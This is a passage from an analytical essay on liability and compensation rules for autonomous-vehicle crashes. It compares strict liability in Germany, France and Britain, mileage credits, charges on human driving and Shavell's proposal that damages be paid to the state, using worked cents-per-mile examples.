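| The companies divide the total by market share | $300,000 | No |
| Each pays a fixed tax per vehicle | Nothing | No |

Logue's rule works like the top row. Abraham and Rabin would begin with market shares and later base each manufacturer's payments on the number and severity of its own claims. The delay is meant to give manufacturers time to build up reliable data, since a company with 200 cars might go years without a serious injury and then have two in a month. But by the time a quarter of all vehicles were autonomous, the large manufacturers would have billions of miles of data, and only newcomers would need a provisional rate.

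Pearl's flat tax gives companies no such incentive, though the remaining lawsuits would provide some. Pearl recognised the problem and proposed that companies protected by the fund should also have to share data with NHTSA and fix the safety problems the agency identified. That could work for faults the agency knows about. But Pearl also wrote that NHTSA had difficulty keeping up with the technology, and the company's engineers will usually learn of a fault first.

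### Strict liability in Germany and France

Germany already applies strict liability to every car. The Road Traffic Act makes a car's keeper, usually its owner, liable for injuries and damage arising from its operation, even if the driver was careful. The main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. If a careful driver hits a pedestrian in Germany, the keeper's insurer pays, though it may pay less if the pedestrian was careless. In most American states, the pedestrian would have no claim against the driver.

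When two cars collide, German courts divide the loss mainly according to how far each one caused the crash. A keeper owes the other keeper nothing if even an ideal driver could not have avoided the collision. The same rules apply if software was driving, so a driverless taxi and a human-driven one start from nearly the same legal position.

In France, a 1985 law lets victims claim compensation as long as a motor vehicle was involved in the accident. Drivers and owners can't avoid paying by pleading force majeure, according to *Grounding the case for a European approach* (Bertolini and Riccaboni, 2020). The law protects pedestrians, cyclists and passengers the most. Adults in these groups generally lose compensation for an injury only if their own inexcusable behaviour was the sole cause of the crash. An injured driver's fault, however, can reduce or eliminate their compensation.

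### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 treats self-driving cars differently from conventional ones. If an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people hurt, including anyone inside, without requiring them to prove a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can also limit what it pays for crashes caused by unauthorised software changes or by an owner's failure to install a safety-critical update.

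Human drivers in Britain are still liable only for negligence. This combination discouraged adoption in De Chiara and colleagues' model, but the gap is narrower in Britain than in the United States. British drivers must have unlimited insurance for injuries to other people, so a careless driver's insurer pays the whole award. The two kinds of car differ mainly in crashes where no one was careless.

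### Who bears the cost in the end

Suppose a privately owned autonomous car in Munich injures a cyclist, who loses €200,000. The keeper's insurer pays the cyclist and can then recover the money from the manufacturer only if it shows a defect or negligence. Otherwise, it passes the cost on to car owners through their premiums.

Bertolini and Riccaboni argued that complicated claims like this would leave owners of autonomous cars paying for crashes and discourage people from buying the cars. They wanted the law to name one party in advance who would always pay. They expected that making owners pay would lead companies to develop cars with a self-driving mode that people could switch off, while making manufacturers pay would lead to vehicles with no controls for the people inside.

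However, the choice between an autonomous car and an ordinary one depends on what the manufacturer and owner pay together. If the Munich insurer recovers €200,000 from the manufacturer, the manufacturer will try to pass this on in the price of its cars. If the insurer recovers nothing, premiums will rise instead. German law makes a car's keeper strictly liable whether or not a human is driving, so a safer autonomous car should still be cheaper to insure.

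Recourse matters more for safety, because the manufacturer can improve the software and the owner can't. Without recourse, the manufacturer benefits from better software only if buyers notice that its cars are cheaper to insure. Abraham and Rabin thought this incentive would be weak, because buyers would have to compare premiums before choosing a car, and the manufacturer would have to work out how much the premiums had affected its sales. This problem doesn't arise when the same company builds the driving system and runs the taxis that use it.

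The European Union's new Product Liability Directive should make recourse easier. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. Dogan (2026), in *Liability for Harm Caused by the Decision-Making System of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that the new directive treats software as a product and allows claims against more of the companies involved. The victim, or an insurer that has compensated the victim, must still prove a defect. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

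In Germany and France, the directive will therefore mostly move costs from car insurers to manufacturers. It will not make manufacturers pay for every crash. Dogan notes that lawyers still disagree about many of the directive's provisions.

### Whether caps matter

Germany caps a keeper's strict liability for injuries at €5 million per crash, or €10 million if the car was driving itself. Neither cap affects an ordinary crash like Ben's, which cost about $200,000. They might reduce payouts if a car hit a coach full of passengers, but victims could still claim more by proving negligence. California's minimum insurance coverage of $30,000 for one injured person affects far more claims, so American insurance limits reduce what human drivers pay much more than Germany's caps do.

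A cap on a manufacturer's total liability for one defect could matter more for autonomous vehicles, because every car in a fleet can have the same fault. The 1985 directive let countries set such a cap for injuries caused by identical products with the same defect, and Germany set it at €85 million. If each victim lost €1 million, a manufacturer would reach the cap after 85 injuries and save nothing in strict liability by preventing the 86th. The new directive does not allow such caps.

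### Paying for bad drivers

Carmakers can object that Logue's rule would make them pay when a customer drives drunk. Careful buyers would also subsidise dangerous ones if everyone paid the same price. In an earlier example, impaired drivers had 13 injury crashes per million miles and everyone else had 3. If each crash cost $50,000, crashes would cost 65 cents per mile of impaired driving and 15 cents per mile of other driving, but a uniform charge would be 20 cents a mile.

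Logue replied that carmakers would pass much of the risk to motor insurers, which know more about individual drivers. Some insurers already offer discounts to people who brake gently, keep to moderate speeds and avoid late-night trips. But they have limited reason to refine their prices because health insurers and taxpayers bear much of the cost of crashes. If motor insurers had to cover all the economic losses, they would gain more from encouraging careful driving. Carmakers might also lease cars instead of selling them, so they could take a car back from someone who had become uninsurable.

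This would require insurers to monitor millions of drivers, which many people would dislike. Abraham and Rabin note that privacy concerns have already held back technology that would report speeding automatically. Without monitoring, human drivers might take less care than they do now, because Logue's rule would also abolish negligence claims against them.

### Dearer cars and duplicate insurance

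Logue expected the rule to make new cars more expensive and asked how low-income families would afford them, since owning a car can help people find better work. The average charge of about $1,300 a year would partly replace existing premiums. Motor insurers already pay out about $600 per vehicle, although some of that is for pain and suffering. The rest of the charge would mostly cover costs that people already bear through health insurance, taxes and uncompensated losses. Someone who rarely drives would gain, but a poor family that drives a lot could lose unless the government returned some of the money.

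*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, a law review article, makes a different objection to strict enterprise liability. It argues that many injured people already have health insurance, so a company's liability insurance would duplicate their cover and make compensation considerably more expensive.

Abraham and Rabin's fund would pay first and reimburse health insurers that had already paid for treatment. Patients would not be paid twice, but two organisations would still have to process the claim. Logue also acknowledged that the same medical care probably costs much more through motor insurers than through health insurers, which are better at controlling medical bills. Lawmakers could let health insurers manage the treatment and bill the carmaker, though they would have less reason to control costs if someone else always paid.

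### Fraud

A fund that pays regardless of fault makes it easier for injured people to claim, but also for people who fake injuries. Blincoe and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of injury payments already go to fraudulent or inflated claims. Recordings from an autonomous vehicle would expose many staged crashes, but they can't show whether someone still has neck pain six months later.

Abraham and Rabin would charge patients small amounts for treatment, partly to discourage them from exaggerating injuries. They cite research finding that existing no-fault car insurance cost more than expected, mainly because it became the first payer of medical bills. Their fund would also pay first, so it too could cost more than expected if the charges to patients were too low to affect how much treatment they sought.

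### Political resistance

Abraham and Rabin hoped that manufacturers, consumers and the public would eventually agree on a bargain, as employers and workers did over workers' compensation. Such a bargain is more plausible for their fund, which protects manufacturers from most lawsuits, than for a rule that covers every new car. Under such a rule, carmakers that mainly sell human-driven cars would face large new costs, and buyers would notice the higher prices before any fall in taxes or health insurance premiums. Lawyers who represent crash victims would lose most of their cases under either plan.

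The newsletter Changing Lanes calls a federal liability law for autonomous vehicles unrealistic and proposes that states act instead. To get a permit, a company would have to accept full liability for crashes that occur under its system's control, though it could later recover money from its suppliers. The newsletter argues that companies confident in their software will accept this condition, so regulators could use it to identify companies that are not ready. It also argues that Texas regulators could add the condition without new legislation, but reports that no jurisdiction has adopted such a rule.

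A permit condition would be easier to introduce than enterprise liability because it would affect only companies that want to run autonomous vehicles. For the same reason, it would not change what human drivers pay, so a new company whose cars were only moderately safer than human drivers would remain at a disadvantage.

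## Penalties for crashes and rewards for crashes avoided

Most proposed rules change who pays after a crash. Lawmakers could also reward companies that operate driverless cars for the crashes they prevent, which the law does not do today. If a driverless taxi hits someone, the company can expect a claim, but it gets nothing when the taxi brakes in time to avoid a driver who runs a stop sign.

### Why the law seldom pays for benefits

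In *Negative Liability*, Dari-Mattiacci (2009) pointed out that people do too much of what harms others and too little of what helps them. In theory, someone who benefits other people should be able to collect money from them, as a victim collects from an injurer. The law has no general rule allowing this and instead deals with benefits through separate, often indirect solutions. An informal essay with the same title by Hanson (1996) gave an extreme example, suggesting that a matchmaker might sue a happily married couple.

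The legal scholar Ariel Porat gives a more ordinary example in *Private Production of Public Goods*. A landowner can spend 15 on a building that is worth 10 to the owner and another 10 to the neighbours. The building is worth 5 more than it costs, but the owner would lose 5 by paying for it alone. Each neighbour hopes the others will contribute, so nobody does, and the owner doesn't build.

Porat thinks the law treats harms and benefits differently because failing to charge people for harms would be worse than failing to pay them for benefits. People who could injure others for free would have no reason to avoid doing so. Requiring them to get consent first would not work, because any one person on the road could then veto all driving. The law therefore lets people create risks and makes them pay afterwards. If people aren't paid for the benefits they create, the worst outcome is that some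 good projects don't happen, since nobody has a similar veto over a useful activity.

The law makes exceptions for some benefits. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can charge for it, and an heir who wins a lawsuit that benefits the other heirs can make them share the cost. Porat would extend these exceptions to other benefits that neither the market nor the government will provide, if a court can value the benefit reliably and collect the money cheaply. The benefit from driverless cars would not meet the last condition. Suppose a fleet prevents $10 million of harm a year in a city of a million people. Each resident gains about $10, which is less than the cost of suing for it, and nobody knows which residents would have been hit. Any payment would have to come from taxpayers or from human drivers as a group.

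A court could instead subtract the benefit from the damages a company owes. Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, start from an act that harms one person by 100 and benefits another by 80. The net harm to society is 20, so in principle the injurer should pay 20. But they found good reasons for courts to be reluctant to subtract benefits. For example, a driver taking a sick passenger to hospital might have a choice between a crowded street and an equally fast empty road. If the driver can subtract the passenger's benefit from any damages, the driver may owe nothing for hitting a pedestrian, and so have no financial reason to take the empty road.

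The same would happen with driverless taxis. Suppose a company's fleet causes $10 million of harm in a year and replaces human driving that would have caused $20 million. Subtracting the benefit would reduce the company's damages to zero. It would then gain nothing by cutting the harm to $5 million, and a fleet that injured nobody would get no reward.

American courts usually consider benefits to third parties when they decide whether someone was careless, but not when they calculate damages. A driver who swerves away from one pedestrian and hits another owes nothing if the swerve was justified and full damages if it was careless. *The Domain of Torts* gives benefits a larger role, arguing that the type of benefit an injurer was seeking determines the form of liability. Even under that approach, a benefit can only reduce what a company owes after a crash. A payment that rewards safe driving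 without rewarding injuries has to be the same whether or not the car crashes.

### A credit for each driverless mile

A mileage credit would do this. The version here is a hypothetical rule built on the cents-per-mile example, in which human driving causes harm *h* and autonomous driving causes harm *a*. Human drivers pay a share *sH* of their harm. The company pays for all the harm its vehicles cause, and for each mile it receives the part of *h* that a human driver would have left to others:

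(1 − *sH*) × *h*.

Its net crash cost per mile is therefore *a* − (1 − *sH*) × *h*, while the human side pays *sH* × *h*. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the autonomous vehicle's advantage:

*sH* × *h* − [*a* − (1 − *sH*) × *h*] = *h* − *a*.

The advantage equals the harm prevented, whatever the value of *sH*. In the example, *h* is 20 cents and *sH* is 40 percent, so the credit is 12 cents a mile. A company whose cars cause 10 cents of harm a mile pays 10 cents, receives 12 and gains 2. The human side pays 8 cents, so the advantage is 10 cents, which is the harm prevented by each mile switched from human to autonomous driving.

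| Harm per autonomous mile | Company's crash cost after the credit | Advantage over human driving | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 cents | 8 cents gained | 16 cents | 16 cents |
| 10 cents | 2 cents gained | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 16 cents | 4 cents paid | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| 25 cents | 13 cents paid | −5 cents | −5 cents |

The bottom row shows a fleet more dangerous than human drivers. It also receives the credit, but its crash costs are still 5 cents a mile higher than those of human drivers. The rule therefore needs no safety threshold, provided the company can pay for all its crashes. A fleet that is only 20 percent safer than human drivers still gets an advantage that matches its benefit.

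The credit does not depend on the company's own crashes, so the company still saves a cent for each cent of harm its engineers remove. If lawmakers instead cut the company's share to 40 percent to match the human share, it would save only 0.4 cents.

Paying the company the whole of *h* would be too generous, because human drivers already pay for some of their harm. The company would receive 20 cents a mile and pay 10, for a net gain of 10 cents. Human drivers pay 8 cents a mile, so the company would be 18 cents a mile better off than they are, while preventing 10 cents of harm.

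### Charging human driving instead

Lawmakers could get the same 10-cent difference by charging human driving 12 cents a mile. The human side would then pay 20 cents and the driverless side 10.

| Cents per mile | No correction | Mileage credit | Charge on human driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human side pays | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Driverless side pays | 10 | −2 | 10 |
| Driverless advantage | −2 | 10 | 10 |
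| Harm missing from the price of a human-driven mile | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Harm missing from the price of a driverless mile | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Economists usually treat rewards and penalties as roughly equivalent incentives. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2021), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, studied what happens when people can also opt out of the regulated activity, as they can here by not traveling. Suppose an extra 10-mile driverless trip causes $1 of expected crash harm and is worth 50 cents more to the passenger than its other costs. Under the charge on human driving, the fare includes that dollar, so the passenger stays home. Under the credit, the crash part of the fare is minus 20 cents, so the passenger takes the trip.

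The charge is therefore better at limiting how much people drive, but harder on people who can't switch. At 12 cents a mile, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would pay $1,440. A family in a small town without driverless taxis would pay that even though it had no safer car to choose. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, argue that rewards can be better than penalties when penalties would impoverish the people who must do the most to comply with a rule. A government could refund the revenue equally to every household. People who drive less than average would then get back more than they paid, but the small-town family might still lose money.

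The main argument against rewards is their cost. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010), in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*, note that a threat can be reused if people comply, because nobody has to carry it out. But a reward must be paid each time someone earns it. The government would owe the mileage credit on every driverless mile, so the cost would grow as the policy succeeded. If driverless cars covered a tenth of the 3.15 trillion miles in Smith's estimate, a 12-cent credit per mile would cost about $38 billion a year. A 12-cent charge per mile on the other nine-tenths would raise about $340 billion.

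The two could be combined so that the charge funds the credit. If *Q* is the driverless share of all miles, a charge of 12 × *Q* cents on each human-driven mile raises just enough for a credit of 12 × (1 − *Q*) cents on each driverless one. When a tenth of miles are driverless, human drivers pay 1.2 cents a mile, or $144 a year for 12,000 miles, and fleets receive 10.8 cents a mile. When half are driverless, both rates are 6 cents. The charge and the credit always add up to 12 cents, so the driverless advantage stays at 10 cents a mile. As human driving disappears, the credit falls to zero, and fleets then pay for all the harm they cause. Early on, though, travel by either kind of car would still be too cheap.

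### Trips that replace no human driving

The credit assumes that each driverless mile replaces a mile of human driving. Suppose only 60 percent do, and the rest either replace bus rides, which cause almost no crash harm, or come from trips that people would not otherwise have made. Each driverless mile then prevents an average of 12 cents of crash harm and causes 10 cents. The government pays 12 cents a mile for a net reduction in harm of 2 cents.

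Cutting the credit to 60 percent of its value, or 7.2 cents, would save money but weaken drivers' incentive to switch. They would gain 5.2 cents a mile by switching, about half the harm they prevent. A single rate can't suit both drivers and bus passengers, and the company can't easily tell which of them has booked a taxi.

Porat and Posner reach a similar conclusion about rewards in general. In their hospital example, the driver should get no credit for the rescue if an ambulance would have taken the passenger anyway. Likewise, a taxi has not prevented a car crash if its passenger would otherwise have taken the bus. A charge on human driving works better than a credit because it encourages drivers to switch without paying a fleet for attracting bus passengers.

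Empty miles would also need separate treatment. If an autonomous taxi drives 8 miles to replace a 5-mile trip in the passenger's own car, a credit on all 8 miles would pay 96 cents, although the passenger's own driving would have caused only 60 cents of harm to others. Paying only for miles with a passenger would fix this and give the company a reason to reduce empty driving. But if the taxi replaced a human-driven Uber, the credit should also cover the empty miles the Uber would have driven.

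### Easy roads and disputed rates

A flat credit would also reward companies for choosing roads where human drivers rarely crash. The following example compares two roads, on both of which human drivers pay for 40 percent of the harm they cause.

| Cents per mile | Easy road | Difficult road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from human driving | 6 | 40 |
| Harm from driverless driving | 5 | 20 |
| Harm prevented | 1 | 20 |
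| Driverless advantage with a flat 12-cent credit | 9.4 | 8 |
| Driverless advantage with a credit for each road | 1 | 20 |

With the flat credit, the company does slightly better on the easy road, where its cars prevent a twentieth as much harm. Separate rates of 3.6 and 24 cents would correct this. Fleets already record where and when they drive, so applying different rates would be simple. Calculating them would be harder because public figures on human driving rarely separate mileage by street or time of day, which is a problem for any human baseline.

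The amounts at stake would guarantee arguments over *h* and *sH*. The federal estimate of nearly $1.4 trillion of crash harm is about 43 cents for each mile Americans drive. If human drivers pay between 6 and 74 percent of that, the right average credit is between about 11 and 40 cents a mile. For a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, the difference is about $58 million a year, enough to hire many economists and lobbyists to argue over the figures. Their evidence would probably conflict, since the two estimates of crash rates among San Francisco's human ride-hailing drivers differ by a factor of four.

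A wrong credit rate wouldn't make the company's engineers less careful, because the company pays for all its own crashes whatever the credit is. This limits the damage from an error, though an excessive credit would still put too many driverless cars on the road. A government unsure of the figures could start near the bottom of the range, where it is unlikely to overpay for trips that replace human driving.

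Both sides of the calculation must also count the same crashes. If *h* includes every crash involving human-driven cars, but the company pays only for crashes its own cars cause, the credit will be too large. The rate should also fall as automatic braking makes human-driven cars safer.

### Paying a company whose car has killed someone

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and receives $1.2 million in credits each month. Then one of its taxis runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. The company owes the full cost of the death, about $9 million by Smith's figure, but the government still sends it that month's $1.2 million. Many people would find that offensive, even if the fleet had prevented several deaths that year.

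The credit would not reduce what the family receives or excuse the taxi's driving. In this respect it is fairer to victims than a safe harbour, which can leave them with nothing. Regulators could still suspend the fleet, and a jury could still award punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Koopman and Widen object that saving many lives does not entitle anyone to take one. Their objection is therefore weaker against a mileage credit than against immunity from lawsuits.

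Lawmakers would probably want to withhold the credit after a death anyway. Losing it for a year would cost this company $14.4 million on top of the $9 million. The company would pay much more than the harm it caused and would have a stronger reason to dispute its responsibility. A charge on human driving avoids this problem because no public money goes to the company, but it would be politically difficult because millions of voters would pay it.

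### Purchase subsidies and insurance discounts

A subsidy for buying a driverless car would be easier to run than a mileage credit. Until September 2025, the United States similarly gave buyers of some new electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. Abraham and Rabin suggested a temporary tax credit for autonomous vehicles too. Buyers would get the money when they have to pay for the vehicle, which would help new fleets that have trouble raising capital.

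But the benefit of a driverless car depends on how far it drives itself. At 12 cents a mile, a $7,500 purchase subsidy covers 62,500 miles, which a taxi would drive in about a year and a family car in about five. The family might also leave the car parked or, if it has a steering wheel, drive it themselves. The subsidy would therefore pay too little for busy taxis and too much for cars that rarely drive themselves.

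Insurance discounts cost the government nothing, and some already reward safety equipment. Florida's insurance code, for example, provides for discounts on cars with factory-installed anti-lock brakes. An insurer that receives fewer claims from self-driving cars has its own reason to charge their owners less.

However, an insurer's discount can't exceed the premium it charges. In the cents-per-mile example, the human driver's premium covers 2 cents a mile of harm to other people. Even free insurance would save someone who switched only 2 cents a mile, while the price of human driving leaves out 12 cents a mile of harm. Higher minimum policy limits for human drivers would increase the possible saving.

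### Shavell's rule

Some proposals use larger penalties instead. Robohub's *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* suggests temporarily doubling liability when a self-driving system is at fault and giving the extra money to the victims. The article puts human drivers' insurance costs at about 6 cents a mile and argues that companies would have to make their cars twice as safe to match that. This is correct if companies and human drivers would otherwise pay for the same share of the harm they cause. If companies already pay for all of it and human drivers pay for 40 percent, doubling the companies' liability means their cars must cause 80 percent less harm than human drivers to match their costs.

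Shavell also wants the people in a crash to face larger costs, but for a different reason. He proposes strict liability with damages paid to the state, for a future in which every car is autonomous. Suppose cars owned by A and B collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000.

| Rule | A's own loss, after compensation | A's payment for B's loss | A's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
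| No liability | $25,000 | 0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the other owner | 0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

If A and B compensate each other, the payments cancel out and each bears half the cost of the crash, as they would with no liability. If they pay the state instead, each bears the whole cost.

Ordinary strict liability and Shavell's rule lead to different choices about both safety and mileage. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 improvement to A's car would prevent 0.025 crashes a year, which is worth $1,250 to society. Under ordinary strict liability, A would save only $625 and would not buy the improvement, but under Shavell's rule A would save the full $1,250 and would buy it. Driving another 1,000 miles would add 0.015 crashes, or $750 of harm. A would make the trips under ordinary strict liability if they were worth more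 than $375, but under Shavell's rule they would have to be worth more than $750.

A and B are strangers who choose their cars and mileage separately, and each could have prevented the whole $50,000 loss by staying at home. Each should therefore take all of it into account, which is why together they bear $100,000 for a crash that costs $50,000.

Making manufacturers strictly liable to the people their cars injure doesn't solve the problem. A's manufacturer would recover its expected payments by charging A $375 per 1,000 miles, and B's manufacturer would compensate A for any loss, so A would again face half the cost. If the manufacturers paid the state instead, A would pay the same mileage fee and also bear A's own losses, for a total of $750.

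Under a negligence rule, manufacturers would build cars that met the legal standard of safety, but their customers would still travel too much. Courts would also have to decide what the standard requires in detail, such as whether sensors should detect black ice. Shavell's rule makes these decisions unnecessary.

The claim that ordinary strict liability changes nothing applies to crashes between two cars with similar losses, but not to crashes in which a car hits a pedestrian. Without liability, the car's owner would bear almost none of the pedestrian's harm, and strict liability makes the owner or manufacturer bear it. Shavell accepts that where injurers and victims are separate groups, ordinary strict liability with a defence when the victim was careless may work tolerably well.

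### The same rule in mixed traffic

Di and colleagues describe Shavell's rule as effectively a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. They doubt that every vehicle will be autonomous soon, if ever, so they studied mixed traffic instead. Shavell argues that the rule would also work in mixed traffic if it covered everyone. If it covered only autonomous cars, and human drivers were still liable only for negligence, human drivers would take proper care but drive too many miles.

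Charging such a penalty only for driverless cars' crashes would also distort the choice of car. Suppose a human-driven car has 4 crashes per million miles and a driverless taxi has 2.5. Each crash involves two vehicles that each lose $25,000, and no one is careless. The human driver bears only their own $25,000 loss per crash, while the taxi company bears its own $25,000 loss and pays the state another $25,000. Per million miles, crashes would cost the human driver $100,000 and the taxi company $125,000, even though the taxi crashes less often.

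| Crash costs per mile | Human-driven car | Driverless taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the taxi company pays the state | 10 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Both sides pay the state | 20 cents | 12.5 cents |

If only the taxi company pays the state, the taxi has higher crash costs than the human-driven car, even though it is safer. Its crash costs would be lower only if it had fewer than half as many crashes. If both sides pay, the taxi's crash costs are 7.5 cents lower, which equals the harm it prevents.

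A mileage credit could also correct this. Human driving in this example causes 20 cents of harm a mile, of which the driver bears 10, so the credit would be the remaining 10 cents. The taxi's net cost would fall to 2.5 cents, again 7.5 cents below the human driver's. The company's payments to the state would cover 6.25 cents of the credit, and taxpayers would pay the other 3.75 cents.

Applying Shavell's rule to human drivers is the more direct solution, but it would be hard to enforce. Two drivers who each lost $2,000 in a collision would owe the state $2,000 each, so they would save $4,000 between them by not reporting it. Most crashes that only damage property already go unreported to the police. Shavell recognises that people might conceal crashes and relies on autonomous cars to record them automatically, but many older human-driven cars lack comparable recorders. Some drivers would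 also be unable to pay unless the law required much more liability insurance than most states do now.

Making everyone in a crash bear its whole cost would produce odd results for pedestrians. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi would receive no damages and would have to pay the state for the damage to the taxi. Lawmakers would almost certainly exempt pedestrians, which would do little to weaken incentives because people already have strong reasons to avoid being hit by a car.

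### Victims without compensation

The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls the idea of paying damages to the state "outlandish" and thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to accept it. The idea resembles a "double liability" rule that Finsinger and Pauly proposed in 1990, under which both parties to an accident bear the full loss and the state collects the damages. Wagner points out that if the theory is correct, legal systems have been wrong for more than two thousand years to make injurers compensate their victims. He asks whether the economic argument requires that result, and suggests that public fines could replace liability altogether.

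Shavell answers that people can insure against their own injuries and property damage. Such insurance is common, and it delivers compensation more cheaply than lawsuits do. Premiums would also reflect how far people travel and how safe their cars are, so the insurance would not undo the incentives.

This argument is persuasive for dented cars but much less so for serious injuries. Suppose a driverless taxi causes Ben $200,000 of losses. The company would pay the state $200,000, and Ben would have to rely on his savings and his own insurance, which probably would not cover pain. A government could require everyone to buy more insurance, but people who couldn't afford it would need help. If the state passed the damages on to the other car's owner, that would bring back the problem the rule is meant to solve.

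De Chiara and colleagues avoid this conflict because the payment they want users to make to the state is in addition to the victim's damages. For the incentives to be exactly right, the amount of that payment has to depend on how good the car's technology is.

Compensation can remain because victims in the model can't prevent crashes, so paying them does not weaken anyone's incentives. But adding the payment to taxi rides would be a mistake, because riders already pay for expected crashes through the fare. It would charge them twice for the same harm and push some of them back to driving themselves.
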